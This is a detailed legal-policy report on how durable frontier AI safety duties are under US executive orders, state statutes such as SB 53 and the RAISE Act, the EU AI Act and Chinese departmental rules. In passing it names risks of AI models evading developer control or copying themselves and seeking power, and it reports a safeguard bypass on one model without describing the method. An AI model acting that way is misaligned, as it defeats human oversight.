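# How easily executive orders, statutes, EU regulations and Chinese departmental rules can be reversed

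## What are the four kinds of rule, and what counts as reversing one?

Since 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union and China have written rules for companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Some of these rules contain a frontier safety duty, a legal duty to assess, reduce, disclose or report severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. US presidents have issued the rules as executive orders, US states as statutes, the EU as a regulation, and Chinese ministries as departmental rules.

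The form of a rule determines what a later government must do to undo the duty it imposes. A US president can withdraw a predecessor's executive order alone and in a day, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's main order on AI. By contrast, no single EU official or institution can change the EU's AI Act.

### Who issues each form, and what ranks above it

Legal systems rank their rules. A lower-ranking rule needs authority from a higher one, and the higher one prevails if they conflict.

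| Form | Who issues it | Where the authority comes from | What ranks above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The US president, as a written directive to federal agencies | The president's constitutional powers, or powers that Congress has granted by statute | The US Constitution and federal statutes |
| State statute | A state legislature, normally with the governor's signature | The state's general power to make law for its residents | The state constitution, valid federal law and the US Constitution |
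| EU regulation | The European Parliament and the Council (ministers of the member states), on a proposal from the European Commission | The EU treaties | The treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights |
| Departmental rule | One or more Chinese ministries or agencies | National laws and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet | Those laws and regulations, and the constitution |

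An executive order binds federal agencies. It can bind a private company only where another law gives the government power over that company, which is why Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry. A state legislature can regulate companies without federal authorization, but valid federal law can override its statutes, which is called preemption. An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, so a new government in France or Italy cannot repeal it for its own country.

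The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and several other agencies issued China's main rule on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023. Its first article, in Digital Policy Alert's translation, lists the national laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress as the rule's basis. Only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee can pass laws of that rank, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the Chinese legislature. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* reported in early November 2026 that China still had no unified AI statute, though an official of the state planning agency promised faster work on a comprehensive one. For now, China regulates AI mostly through ministries' rules.

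### Which frontier safety duties exist today

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, is no longer in force and now serves only as a precedent. It required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

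The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, reuses the 10²⁶ threshold. A developer above it with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines such a risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, after a model has given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Penalties run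 up to $1 million per violation.

Much of the substance of SB 53 is in a framework that the developer writes. A developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer's commitments could therefore weaken without any change to the statute.

New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, who the law firm Davis Polk says must publish and follow risk frameworks much like California's. Developers must also report safety incidents. Unlike California's law, the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so officials will be able to adjust some of the detail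 without going back to the legislature.

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The act closely follows the California and New York statutes, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that it also requires large companies to undergo yearly independent audits, which California's SB 53 does not require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Because the state laws overlap, if one state repealed its law, a company operating nationwide would still have much the same duties in the others.

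The EU's duties are broader and apply from a lower threshold. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 53 covers general-purpose models generally and requires providers to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds safety duties for providers of systemic-risk models, who must test them, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later. The law firm Cooley notes that the 2026 amendment of the act did not change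 this timetable.

China's generative AI measures hardly address catastrophic risk. Zou's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence* describes them as aimed chiefly at the safety and security of content. They apply to services offered to the public and exclude research and purely internal use, where California's lawmakers asked for extra reports. Later measures follow the same pattern. The AI companion measures, in force since July 2026, deal with emotional dependency, minors and forbidden content. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the highest fine under them at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000. The ministries could not have set it much higher, because the State Council caps the fines that a departmental rule may create. Ethics review measures from March 2026 come a little closer to frontier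 safety by requiring expert review of some high-risk work, but the triggers Latham & Watkins lists are effects on people's behavior, emotions or health.

Chinese officials do worry about extreme AI risks, but they have expressed that worry in frameworks and guidelines rather than binding rules. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern from a 2024 safety framework, whose drafters would not rule out an AI that copies itself and seeks power, through a sharper 2025 version to joint guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks and call on developers to better detect and block improper behavior by agents. But frameworks are not law, and guidelines rank below departmental rules and cannot create penalties. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework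 to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, observed that after issuing its generative AI rules, the internet regulator did not rush to make new binding ones and kept its influence through yearly framework updates from TC260, a standards committee. The regulator has since joined in issuing binding rules on subjects such as AI companions, but the observation still holds for extreme risks. The national legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but *AI Safety in China #23*, from the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI, reads it as creating no new binding obligations for developers.

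So Beijing could drop its concern with loss of control without repealing any departmental rule. The Chinese case can still show how durable departmental rules are, which matters because a future frontier safety duty may well be issued as one.

### Formal and effective reversal

In a formal reversal, someone with power over a rule's text changes it. Repeal (for an executive order, revocation) removes the rule. Amendment alters part of it and can loosen or tighten it. The EU's 2026 amendment did both, postponing some duties and banning apps that make fake nude images. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the developer still owes a particular duty, from the same date and under the same penalty, rather than whether the act as a whole has been reversed.

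By that definition, some modest-looking edits are partial reversals. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state's March 2026 amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the original bill on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, so the amendment completed a bargain more than it undid one, and it did not result from a change of government. Another example is the AI Act's provision on AI literacy. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now the Commission and the member states must support them in doing so. Cooley thinks the substance survives, though by the firm's own description the duty has moved from companies to the Commission and the member states.

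Delaying a rule is one way to amend it. The EU's lawmakers moved the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties are still in the act, but nobody has to perform them during those sixteen months. Legislators who would never vote to repeal a rule may agree to postpone it, even more than once.

A rule is effectively reversed when its text stays in place but loses its force. This can happen because officials don't enforce it. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53, so most of the statute can go unenforced if that one official declines to sue, although employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can still go to court themselves. A higher authority can also override a rule. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly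 conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order did not itself strike down any state law. For that, the agencies need a higher authority, which in practice means Congress, a federal regulation backed by a statute, or a court.

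### Four measures of how hard a reversal is

The first question for each legal form is whose agreement a change requires. Political scientists call a person or body whose agreement is necessary a veto player. An executive order has one, the president in office. China's president promulgates every national law but cannot veto a bill, as NPC Observer points out, so the office does not make its holder a veto player. The Communist Party's leadership is a veto player in practice, because it can stop a bill whatever the formal procedure provides. Two chambers controlled by one disciplined party may act as a single player, so counting chambers can overstate the number of veto players.

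The next factor is the shortest time a reversal can lawfully take, since a government in a hurry will look for the fastest route. This can be much shorter than the usual time. A Chinese bill normally goes through three reviews over six to fourteen months, but one review is enough in an emergency, or for a narrow or partial amendment on which the parties basically agree.

The third measure is what survives after a rule is revoked. While a rule is in force, people can publish frameworks, sign contracts and staff new offices, and other lawmakers can copy its numerical thresholds. Some of this keeps working for years after the revocation, and some lapses within weeks.

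Last, how easily a rule can be reversed depends on who can challenge the reversal in court, since an unlawful repeal stands if nobody has the right to sue over it. A company that objects to a duty may also ask a judge to strike it down, which would end the duty without politicians having to repeal it.

### What turnover means in each capital

Political turnover is a change in who governs or, in a one-party state, in what the leadership wants. A new US president takes control of all existing executive orders on inauguration day, while Congress changes on its own election schedule. Democrats won back both houses in November 2026, as Caixin reported, but the presidency did not change hands. The election had no direct effect on executive orders, but it may matter a good deal for a federal statute that would preempt state law.

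In California and New York, one party has held both the governorship and the legislature for years, so the more likely change is a new governor of the same party with different priorities or donors. Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, must leave office in January 2027 because of term limits. A change of power in Washington may threaten a state law more than a change in the state's own government.

The EU has no single election that replaces its government. Voters choose the Parliament every five years, a new Commission follows, and the Council's ministers change gradually as the 27 member countries hold their own elections. Priorities can also shift without a change of leader. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed postponing parts of the act in 2025.

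No opposition party can win office in China, so turnover means a reshuffle of officials or a new policy from the top leadership. On November 6, 2026, the legislature's Standing Committee removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). That ministry had co-signed the rules on AI companions seven months earlier, and the rules stayed in force. A change in Xi Jinping's position would matter far more. In July 2026 he said that AI should "always remain under human control", and ministries now take that statement into account when they write or revise AI rules.

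## How does a president undo an executive order, and what survives?

A president revokes an executive order by signing another one, which normally takes effect immediately. Congress does not vote on it, the public gets no chance to comment, and the president does not have to give reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, an order does not expire when the president who issued it leaves office. A successor who wants to end it has to revoke it.

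Presidents have reversed some orders each time the White House changed party. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush made most federal contractors post a notice telling employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993. George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in January 2009. Each of the three revocations came within a month of the new president taking office.

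Congress can pass a statute cancelling an order that rests on powers it gave the president, but the president can veto the statute. A president who agreed with Congress could revoke the order without one. Congress can do more to preserve an order, by writing it into a statute. It did this with a series of orders imposing sanctions on Russia, and presidents must now follow the statute's own procedure to lift them. Congress never wrote Biden's AI order into a statute.

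The president can act without giving reasons because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. That act makes federal agencies consult the public on most binding rules and lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. Opponents of an order therefore often sue the agency that carries it out, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Suing the agency is less useful against a revocation, because the old order stops binding anyone before any agency acts.

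### The end of Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation takes up one line of a list in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), between an order on Covid vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The list covers 78 orders and memoranda, according to a follow-up order, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

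Trump gave reasons for the list as a whole, but they concern diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation, and none concerns AI. If an agency had repealed an AI regulation with that explanation, a court would very likely have reinstated the regulation. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, printed Trump's order only on January 28, eight days after Biden's order stopped applying.

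Order 14148 had already revoked Biden's Order 14110 when Trump issued Order 14179 on January 23. Some law-firm notes mistakenly say that Order 14179 revoked it, which is understandable because that order's opening says it revokes certain AI policies. But the text printed in the Federal Register (2025) refers to Order 14110 as already revoked. Trump's report to Congress that March, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), also names Order 14148 as the revoking order. He sent the report under laws on emergency powers, and it informed Congress of the revocation without asking for its consent.

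In section 5 of Order 14179, Trump directed three White House officials to review all the actions agencies had already taken under Biden's order and identify any that might hinder American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the identified actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If an agency could not finish at once, it had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed until it did.

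The references to proposals and to applicable law reflect the limit of what Trump could do alone. A binding regulation that an agency issues in response to an order gets its legal force from a statute, and it stays in force until the agency completes the procedure for repealing it. Biden's order had produced almost no binding regulations for AI developers.

### What ended and what carried on

The order's main frontier safety duty was reporting to the Commerce Department. Commerce had collected a first round of reports in early 2024 through a survey under the Defense Production Act. The revocation removed the president's instruction to keep collecting them but left the act in place, since only Congress can change it. A later president could therefore order the reports again as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

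Commerce had also tried to make the duty harder to reverse by putting it in a regulation. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which would have applied to companies that train advanced models or own very large computing clusters. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have had to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions. The bureau had not finalized the regulation when Biden left office. A proposed regulation binds nobody, so the new administration had nothing to repeal.

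A second draft regulation, which Commerce proposed in January 2024, would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of those customers trained a large model. It rested partly on Biden's order and partly on one that Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term. Trump's order stayed in force, so the proposal kept part of its legal basis, but it too was unfinished.

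Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, governed how agencies used and bought AI. Trump gave the office 60 days to revise them, and it issued replacements in early April 2025. The new versions dropped a good deal but kept each agency's chief AI officer and a set of minimum precautions for high-impact uses. One reason the memoranda were replaced rather than just withdrawn is that statutes required the office to issue guidance on the subject, though the president could change what the guidance said.

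The AI Safety Institute survived under another name. Commerce had set it up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and assigned it much of the testing work in Biden's order. The order itself did not create the institute, so revoking the order did not abolish it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security risks and foreign competitors' models.

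Before the change of president, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements neither provided for public transparency about the tests nor covered every frontier company. Because the agreements depended on the companies' consent, they could continue without an executive order.

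NIST's written guidance also survived. Its main framework for managing AI risks dates from January 2023, nine months before Biden's order, and had its legal basis in a 2020 statute. NIST wrote a companion document on generative AI because of the order, and that document stayed available after the revocation. Companies can ignore both without penalty, which makes them weak safety measures but also gave the new administration little reason to hurry to withdraw them.

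The order's numerical threshold has survived most securely, because it is now part of California's SB 53, which no president can revoke by signing an order. The federal government kept the parts of Biden's program that relied on cooperation but lost the part that imposed a duty on developers.

### Why a finished regulation is harder to undo

How quickly a new president can reverse a predecessor's policy depends on its legal form. FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, a summary of congressional research from the first Trump transition, distinguishes executive orders and agency policy statements, which a president can change more or less at once, from agency rules. Repealing a rule takes much longer because the Administrative Procedure Act treats repeal as a kind of rulemaking.

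An agency that wants to repeal a regulation normally has to publish a proposal and give the public time to comment, often 30 to 60 days. It must then consider the comments, answer the significant ones, and publish a final version with an explanation. The change usually takes effect at least 30 days later. Including the drafting and White House review that come first, the process often takes more than a year.

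An agency's explanation for repealing a rule matters because judges can review it. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The agency had dropped the whole rule because it thought the seatbelts might not work, without explaining why it did not simply require airbags. The ruling established that an agency needs a reasoned explanation to remove a rule, just as it does to make one.

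*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) set out what an agency must do when it changes a policy. The Federal Communications Commission had started treating even isolated swear words on television as violations, after years of tolerating them, and the Supreme Court upheld the change. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a more detailed justification if the new policy contradicts the agency's earlier factual findings or if people have come to rely on the old policy.

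That second situation arose in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the Trump administration had tried to end DACA, a program that gave about 700,000 people brought to the country as children protection from deportation and permission to work. The Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the department had not properly considered how much those people had come to depend on the program, or considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits. The Court also refused to accept better reasons that the department supplied later. All nine justices agreed that the department had the power to end DACA, but the program outlived Trump's first term because of how the department had tried to end it.

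DACA began as a departmental memorandum, with no public comment period, so the duty to give reasons can give even an informal agency policy some protection against reversal. A president who personally revokes an order does not have to give reasons.

If Biden's officials had finished Commerce's reporting regulation in time, it would have outlived the order, but the new administration might still have repealed it without a court challenge. The administration would have had to explain why the government no longer needed information that it had recently found necessary for national defense. But a court would have reviewed that explanation only if someone sued, and a person can sue in federal court only over a concrete injury of their own. DACA had hundreds of thousands of beneficiaries, with universities and states on their side. The developers' reports would have gone to Commerce in confidence.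 The companies would probably not have sued to keep a duty they disliked, and members of the public would have struggled to show that losing reports they had never been allowed to read had injured them. A regulation that makes developers publish their safety information would be easier to defend in court, because readers would lose something they had a right to see.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies skip public comment for "good cause", but courts have usually read this exception narrowly. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to use the exception to repeal regulations they considered unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. An agency that does this saves months but risks having a court restore the regulation.

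### How Congress can cancel a new regulation

A regulation is easiest to reverse just after an agency finishes it. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can cancel a rule by passing a joint resolution in both chambers. The president must then sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. The filibuster lets 41 of the 100 senators block most bills, but they cannot use it against this resolution if the Senate acts within the act's limit of 60 session days, so a simple majority is enough.

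Presidents seldom sign resolutions cancelling their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act mostly works just after a new president takes office. If an agency submits a rule to Congress during roughly the last 60 working days of a session, the next Congress gets a new period to reject it. Congress cancelled only one rule under the act before 2017, then sixteen in the first two years of Trump's first term.

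Cancellation under the act goes further than an ordinary repeal. The agency may not reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new statute allowing it. Courts mostly cannot review the cancellation, and Congress does not have to answer public comments or justify its decision with evidence.

If Commerce had finished its regulation, it would have been open to this review. For the change of government in January 2025, the review period reached back to about August 2024, and the bureau did not propose its regulation until September. Any final version would therefore have faced a Republican Congress and a president who had campaigned against Biden's AI order. They could have cancelled it within months and barred Commerce from issuing anything similar. Because the bureau never finished, a future administration is still free to propose the same regulation. A president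 who wants a safety regulation to last would do better to finish it by the summer of an election year.

The act does not apply to executive orders, since the president is not an agency. A president can revoke an order without using it and can reissue, word for word, an order that a predecessor revoked.

### A finished rule that fell anyway

One Biden-era AI rule did reach its final form, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration issued in its last week. It set worldwide limits on exports of advanced chips and extended export controls to the weights of the most capable models. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, but on May 13 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was rescinding the rule.

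The bureau could move so fast because Congress has exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirement of public comment and from most of its provisions on judicial review. Biden's officials had used the same exemption to put the rule into force without the usual procedure. A frontier safety duty written as an export control is therefore not much harder to remove than an executive order, even after an agency has published it as a regulation.

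Lawyers describe the AI Diffusion Rule's present status differently. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded in May 2025. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), published more than a year later, refers instead to a policy of not enforcing it. This implies that the text may still be part of the regulations, in which case a later administration could start enforcing it without making a new rule. In May 2025, the Trump administration promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block wrote in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that it could not tell what form the replacement would take or when it would arrive.

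### How fast executive power can be used in the other direction

In June 2026 Trump's officials were building up controls on frontier models as quickly as they had earlier removed them. In April Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing system.

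The order left much for officials to decide. The Congressional Research Service observed that the order did not define the models it covered or provide new money, and that the framework would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Heath (2026) argued on June 8 in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking.

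That discretion turned out to be broader than the order suggested. Four days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before the company could give any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it considered the bypass minor.

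Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Lutnick signed this letter. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

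The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce cited its power to place interim controls on emerging technology, and a regulation about military intelligence users in a few countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill then pending in Congress would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The essay in the Harvard Law Review reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. A person who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or source code, so it is hard to see what Anthropic has released to them. The government's best answer is probably that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting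 enough of its replies.

A customer of Anthropic sued on June 23. Three days later Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on June 30 Commerce lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The controls lasted 18 days. Because they ended so soon after the lawsuit, there was little left for a court to strike down, and Commerce can still try the same legal theory again.

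The episode seems to have influenced other companies. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and it received approval for a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to an unofficial licensing system, which contradicts the June order. The center is a left-leaning advocacy group and a frequent critic of Trump, but its account of the pressure on OpenAI is plausible because the company had just seen a competitor suddenly lose its best products.

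The claim of contradiction is weaker as a matter of law. Section 3(c) provides only that the order's section on frontier models does not authorize licensing. It does not forbid officials to require licenses under another law, and Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act. Even a clear promise never to license models would have bound the administration only until Trump signed a different order. Trump or the next president can just as easily revoke Order 14365, Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

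Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had seen it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources. Order 14110 was public when Trump revoked it, but officials could weaken or drop the present framework without the public finding out.

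## What does it take for a state to amend or repeal its own AI law?

A state can undo its own AI law only by passing another law. A governor cannot cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act by signing an order, the way Trump cancelled Executive Order 14110. A repeal needs a majority in both chambers of the legislature and either the governor's approval or enough votes to override a veto.

That makes outright repeal fairly hard. Delaying or weakening a law takes the same votes, but legislators are much more willing to do it. New York rewrote its frontier law just over three months after the governor signed it. Colorado postponed a broader AI act and then replaced it. Democrats controlled both states when the original laws passed and when they were cut back.

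### How California would repeal SB 53

A member of the Assembly or the Senate would first introduce a repeal bill. In the California State Senate's flowchart, the chamber's Rules Committee then assigns the bill to another committee, which can pass it, amend it or hold it. Most bills held in committee die there. A bill that leaves committee has a second reading and then a third, when the whole chamber takes a recorded vote.

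The bill needs a majority of all members to pass: 41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. The other chamber then repeats the process. If it changes the bill, the first chamber has to accept the changes. If the first chamber refuses, three members from each chamber try to negotiate a version that both will pass, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*.

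Article IV, section 8 of California's constitution slows amendment or repeal by imposing two waiting periods. Committees generally cannot act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three quarters of the chamber's members waive the wait. The final text must also be online for 72 hours before the vote, according to CSQ's *How the Three-Part California Legislative Session Works* (2022), unless the governor states that an emergency requires the bill. Legislators can avoid the first wait by replacing the contents of a bill they introduced months earlier. They did this with the California Consumer Privacy Act, putting its text into an old bill on June 21, 2018. Both chambers passed it and the governor signed it on June 28.

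California's governor normally has 12 days to sign a bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned, and 30 days for the hundreds of bills that arrive at the end of a session, according to the California Globe. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* says they have only 60 days to do so, not counting joint recesses. The California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* calls overrides "extremely rare". In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, and the legislature did not override him, even though his own party controlled it.

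An ordinary statute in California takes effect on the first January 1 that falls at least 90 days after enactment. If the legislature passed a repeal of SB 53 in the summer of 2027 and the new governor signed it that September, developers would still have to comply with all of SB 53 until January 1, 2028.

An urgency bill takes effect immediately. It needs two thirds of each chamber (54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate) and a declaration by the legislature that it is necessary for public peace, health or safety, a standard described in the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. That declaration would be awkward in a bill repealing a safety law, but courts have usually deferred to the legislature's judgment. California could repeal SB 53 in about a week if two thirds of both chambers and the governor supported it.

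The slower route also lets voters intervene. Under Article II of the constitution, opponents of a new statute have 90 days to collect signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. If they succeed, the statute does not take effect unless voters approve it. Supporters of SB 53 could use a referendum to suspend an ordinary repeal, perhaps for more than a year, but not a repeal passed as an urgency bill. Developers could have tried a referendum against SB 53 itself in late 2025, but the statute took effect on schedule.

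### Where New York differs

New York also requires a majority of all members in each chamber to pass a bill, and two thirds of each to override a veto. Its constitution makes legislators wait three days after a bill reaches their desks in final form, but the governor can waive the wait with a "message of necessity". So a governor who wants a repeal can help the legislature pass one in a day.

New York, unlike California, does not require a two-thirds vote for a law to take effect immediately. A new statute takes effect 20 days after it becomes law unless it names another date, and a simple majority can choose any date, including the day of signing. Voters also cannot petition for a referendum on it. If leaders in both states equally wanted repeal, the RAISE Act would be easier to end quickly than SB 53.

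New York governors also have more time to bargain. The legislature usually passes most of its bills by June and sends many to the governor over the following months. Legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Hochul signed it on December 19.

### What has happened to SB 53 and RAISE since they passed

SB 53 had a fairly calm start compared with SB 1047, on which nearly every large Silicon Valley firm had taken a side. The bill grew out of a report on frontier AI policy that independent scholars wrote for the state (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, after the legislature had recessed for the year, and it was already in force when members returned in January.

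The statute also requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to amend the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. Those definitions determine which companies have duties under the law. A new computing threshold could extend the law to more companies or exempt most of those it covers, and the legislature could present either change as a routine update.

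Governor Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with a near-verbatim copy of California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, accepted California's text as the base and negotiated some stronger provisions back in.

They settled the matter through a chapter amendment, which is common in New York. The governor signs the bill that the legislature passed, and in return legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the agreed changes, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance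 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The agreement was political and had no legal force. If legislators had changed their minds, the original text would have remained law and taken effect 90 days after signature instead of on January 1, 2027. But legislators depend on the governor to sign their other bills, and they kept the agreement. The sponsors introduced the amending bill in the Assembly on January 6, 2026, and in the Senate two days later. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* reports that the Senate passed it 58–1 on January 28 and the Assembly passed it on March 11. Hochul signed it on March 27.

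The largest change concerns who owes the heaviest duties. The original statute defined large developers by how much they had spent on computing power to train their models. The amended one uses yearly revenue above $500 million, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. A well-funded laboratory that trains very large models but sells little could have been a large developer under the first test but not the second, even though a model can be dangerous before it earns money.

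The June 2025 bill had also barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's statute, the basis for the rewrite, has no such ban. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90% as well.

The changes left New York with a weaker law than the one its legislature had passed, but one that is stronger than California's in a few respects. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists additions on disclosing a developer's ownership and on regulatory oversight.

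### Colorado's AI Act, from signature to replacement

Colorado is the fullest test so far of whether a state AI law survives pressure. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, was the first broad AI law in any US state. It governed high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care. It contained no frontier safety duty, so a company owed nothing under the act merely for building a very capable model.

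Companies that made or used AI for such decisions had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the other main duties, which included risk-management programs, impact assessments, notices to consumers, and rights to correct data and appeal. The attorney general could seek up to $20,000 per violation. The duties were to take effect on February 1, 2026.

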